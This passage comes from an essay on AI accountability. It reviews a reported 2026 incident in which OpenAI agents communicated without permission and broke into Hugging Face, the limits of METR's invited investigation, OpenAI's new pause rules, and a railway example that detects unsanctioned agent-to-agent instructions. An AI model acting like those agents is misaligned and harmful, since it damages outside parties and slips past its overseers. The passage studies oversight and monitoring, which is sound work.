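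Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. It was also a failure of internal answerability, because the company had the information but the leaders who needed it did not get it or did not see what it meant. An accountability agreement could have let those leaders demand an explanation whenever agents communicated without permission. An inquiry into the decision of 27 June should establish what the on-call staff knew, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and who was entitled to review their advice.

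Afterwards, OpenAI gave explanations to several audiences. Its response teams reported to executives, and OpenAI (2026) announced in its first public statement that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but they had no independent right to this access. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

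Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July, but says that virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Both periods begin after May, so METR could not examine how the first signs that month had gone unanswered.

METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Its findings are still valuable, because without them OpenAI's account would have been much harder to check. But an investigator who depends on an invitation is in a weaker position than the account-taker in the Turin protocol, who has an agreed right to an answer.

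METR had set out a wider range of questions for such inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that they include which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. To answer them, a company would have to keep records of training and safeguards as well as the five kinds of record listed for the railway.

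The amount of evidence was a problem too. The message board contained about 1.2 million entries, and many transcripts were extremely long, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. An index of who assigned work to whom would make such an investigation easier, but it would have to include the agents' unofficial assignments.

OpenAI says it is introducing clearer rules about when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Like the railway countdown, this makes the safer action the default. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If that is right, a pause after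 30 minutes would have been soon enough, but this is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight.

The railway company can look for unplanned structures without waiting for an accident. Its organisation model lists which agents share a group, and its message logs record which agents communicate. Comparing the two each week would reveal, for example, that the planning agent had begun sending instructions to the drone. The duty manager could then forbid this, or approve it and add it to the model.
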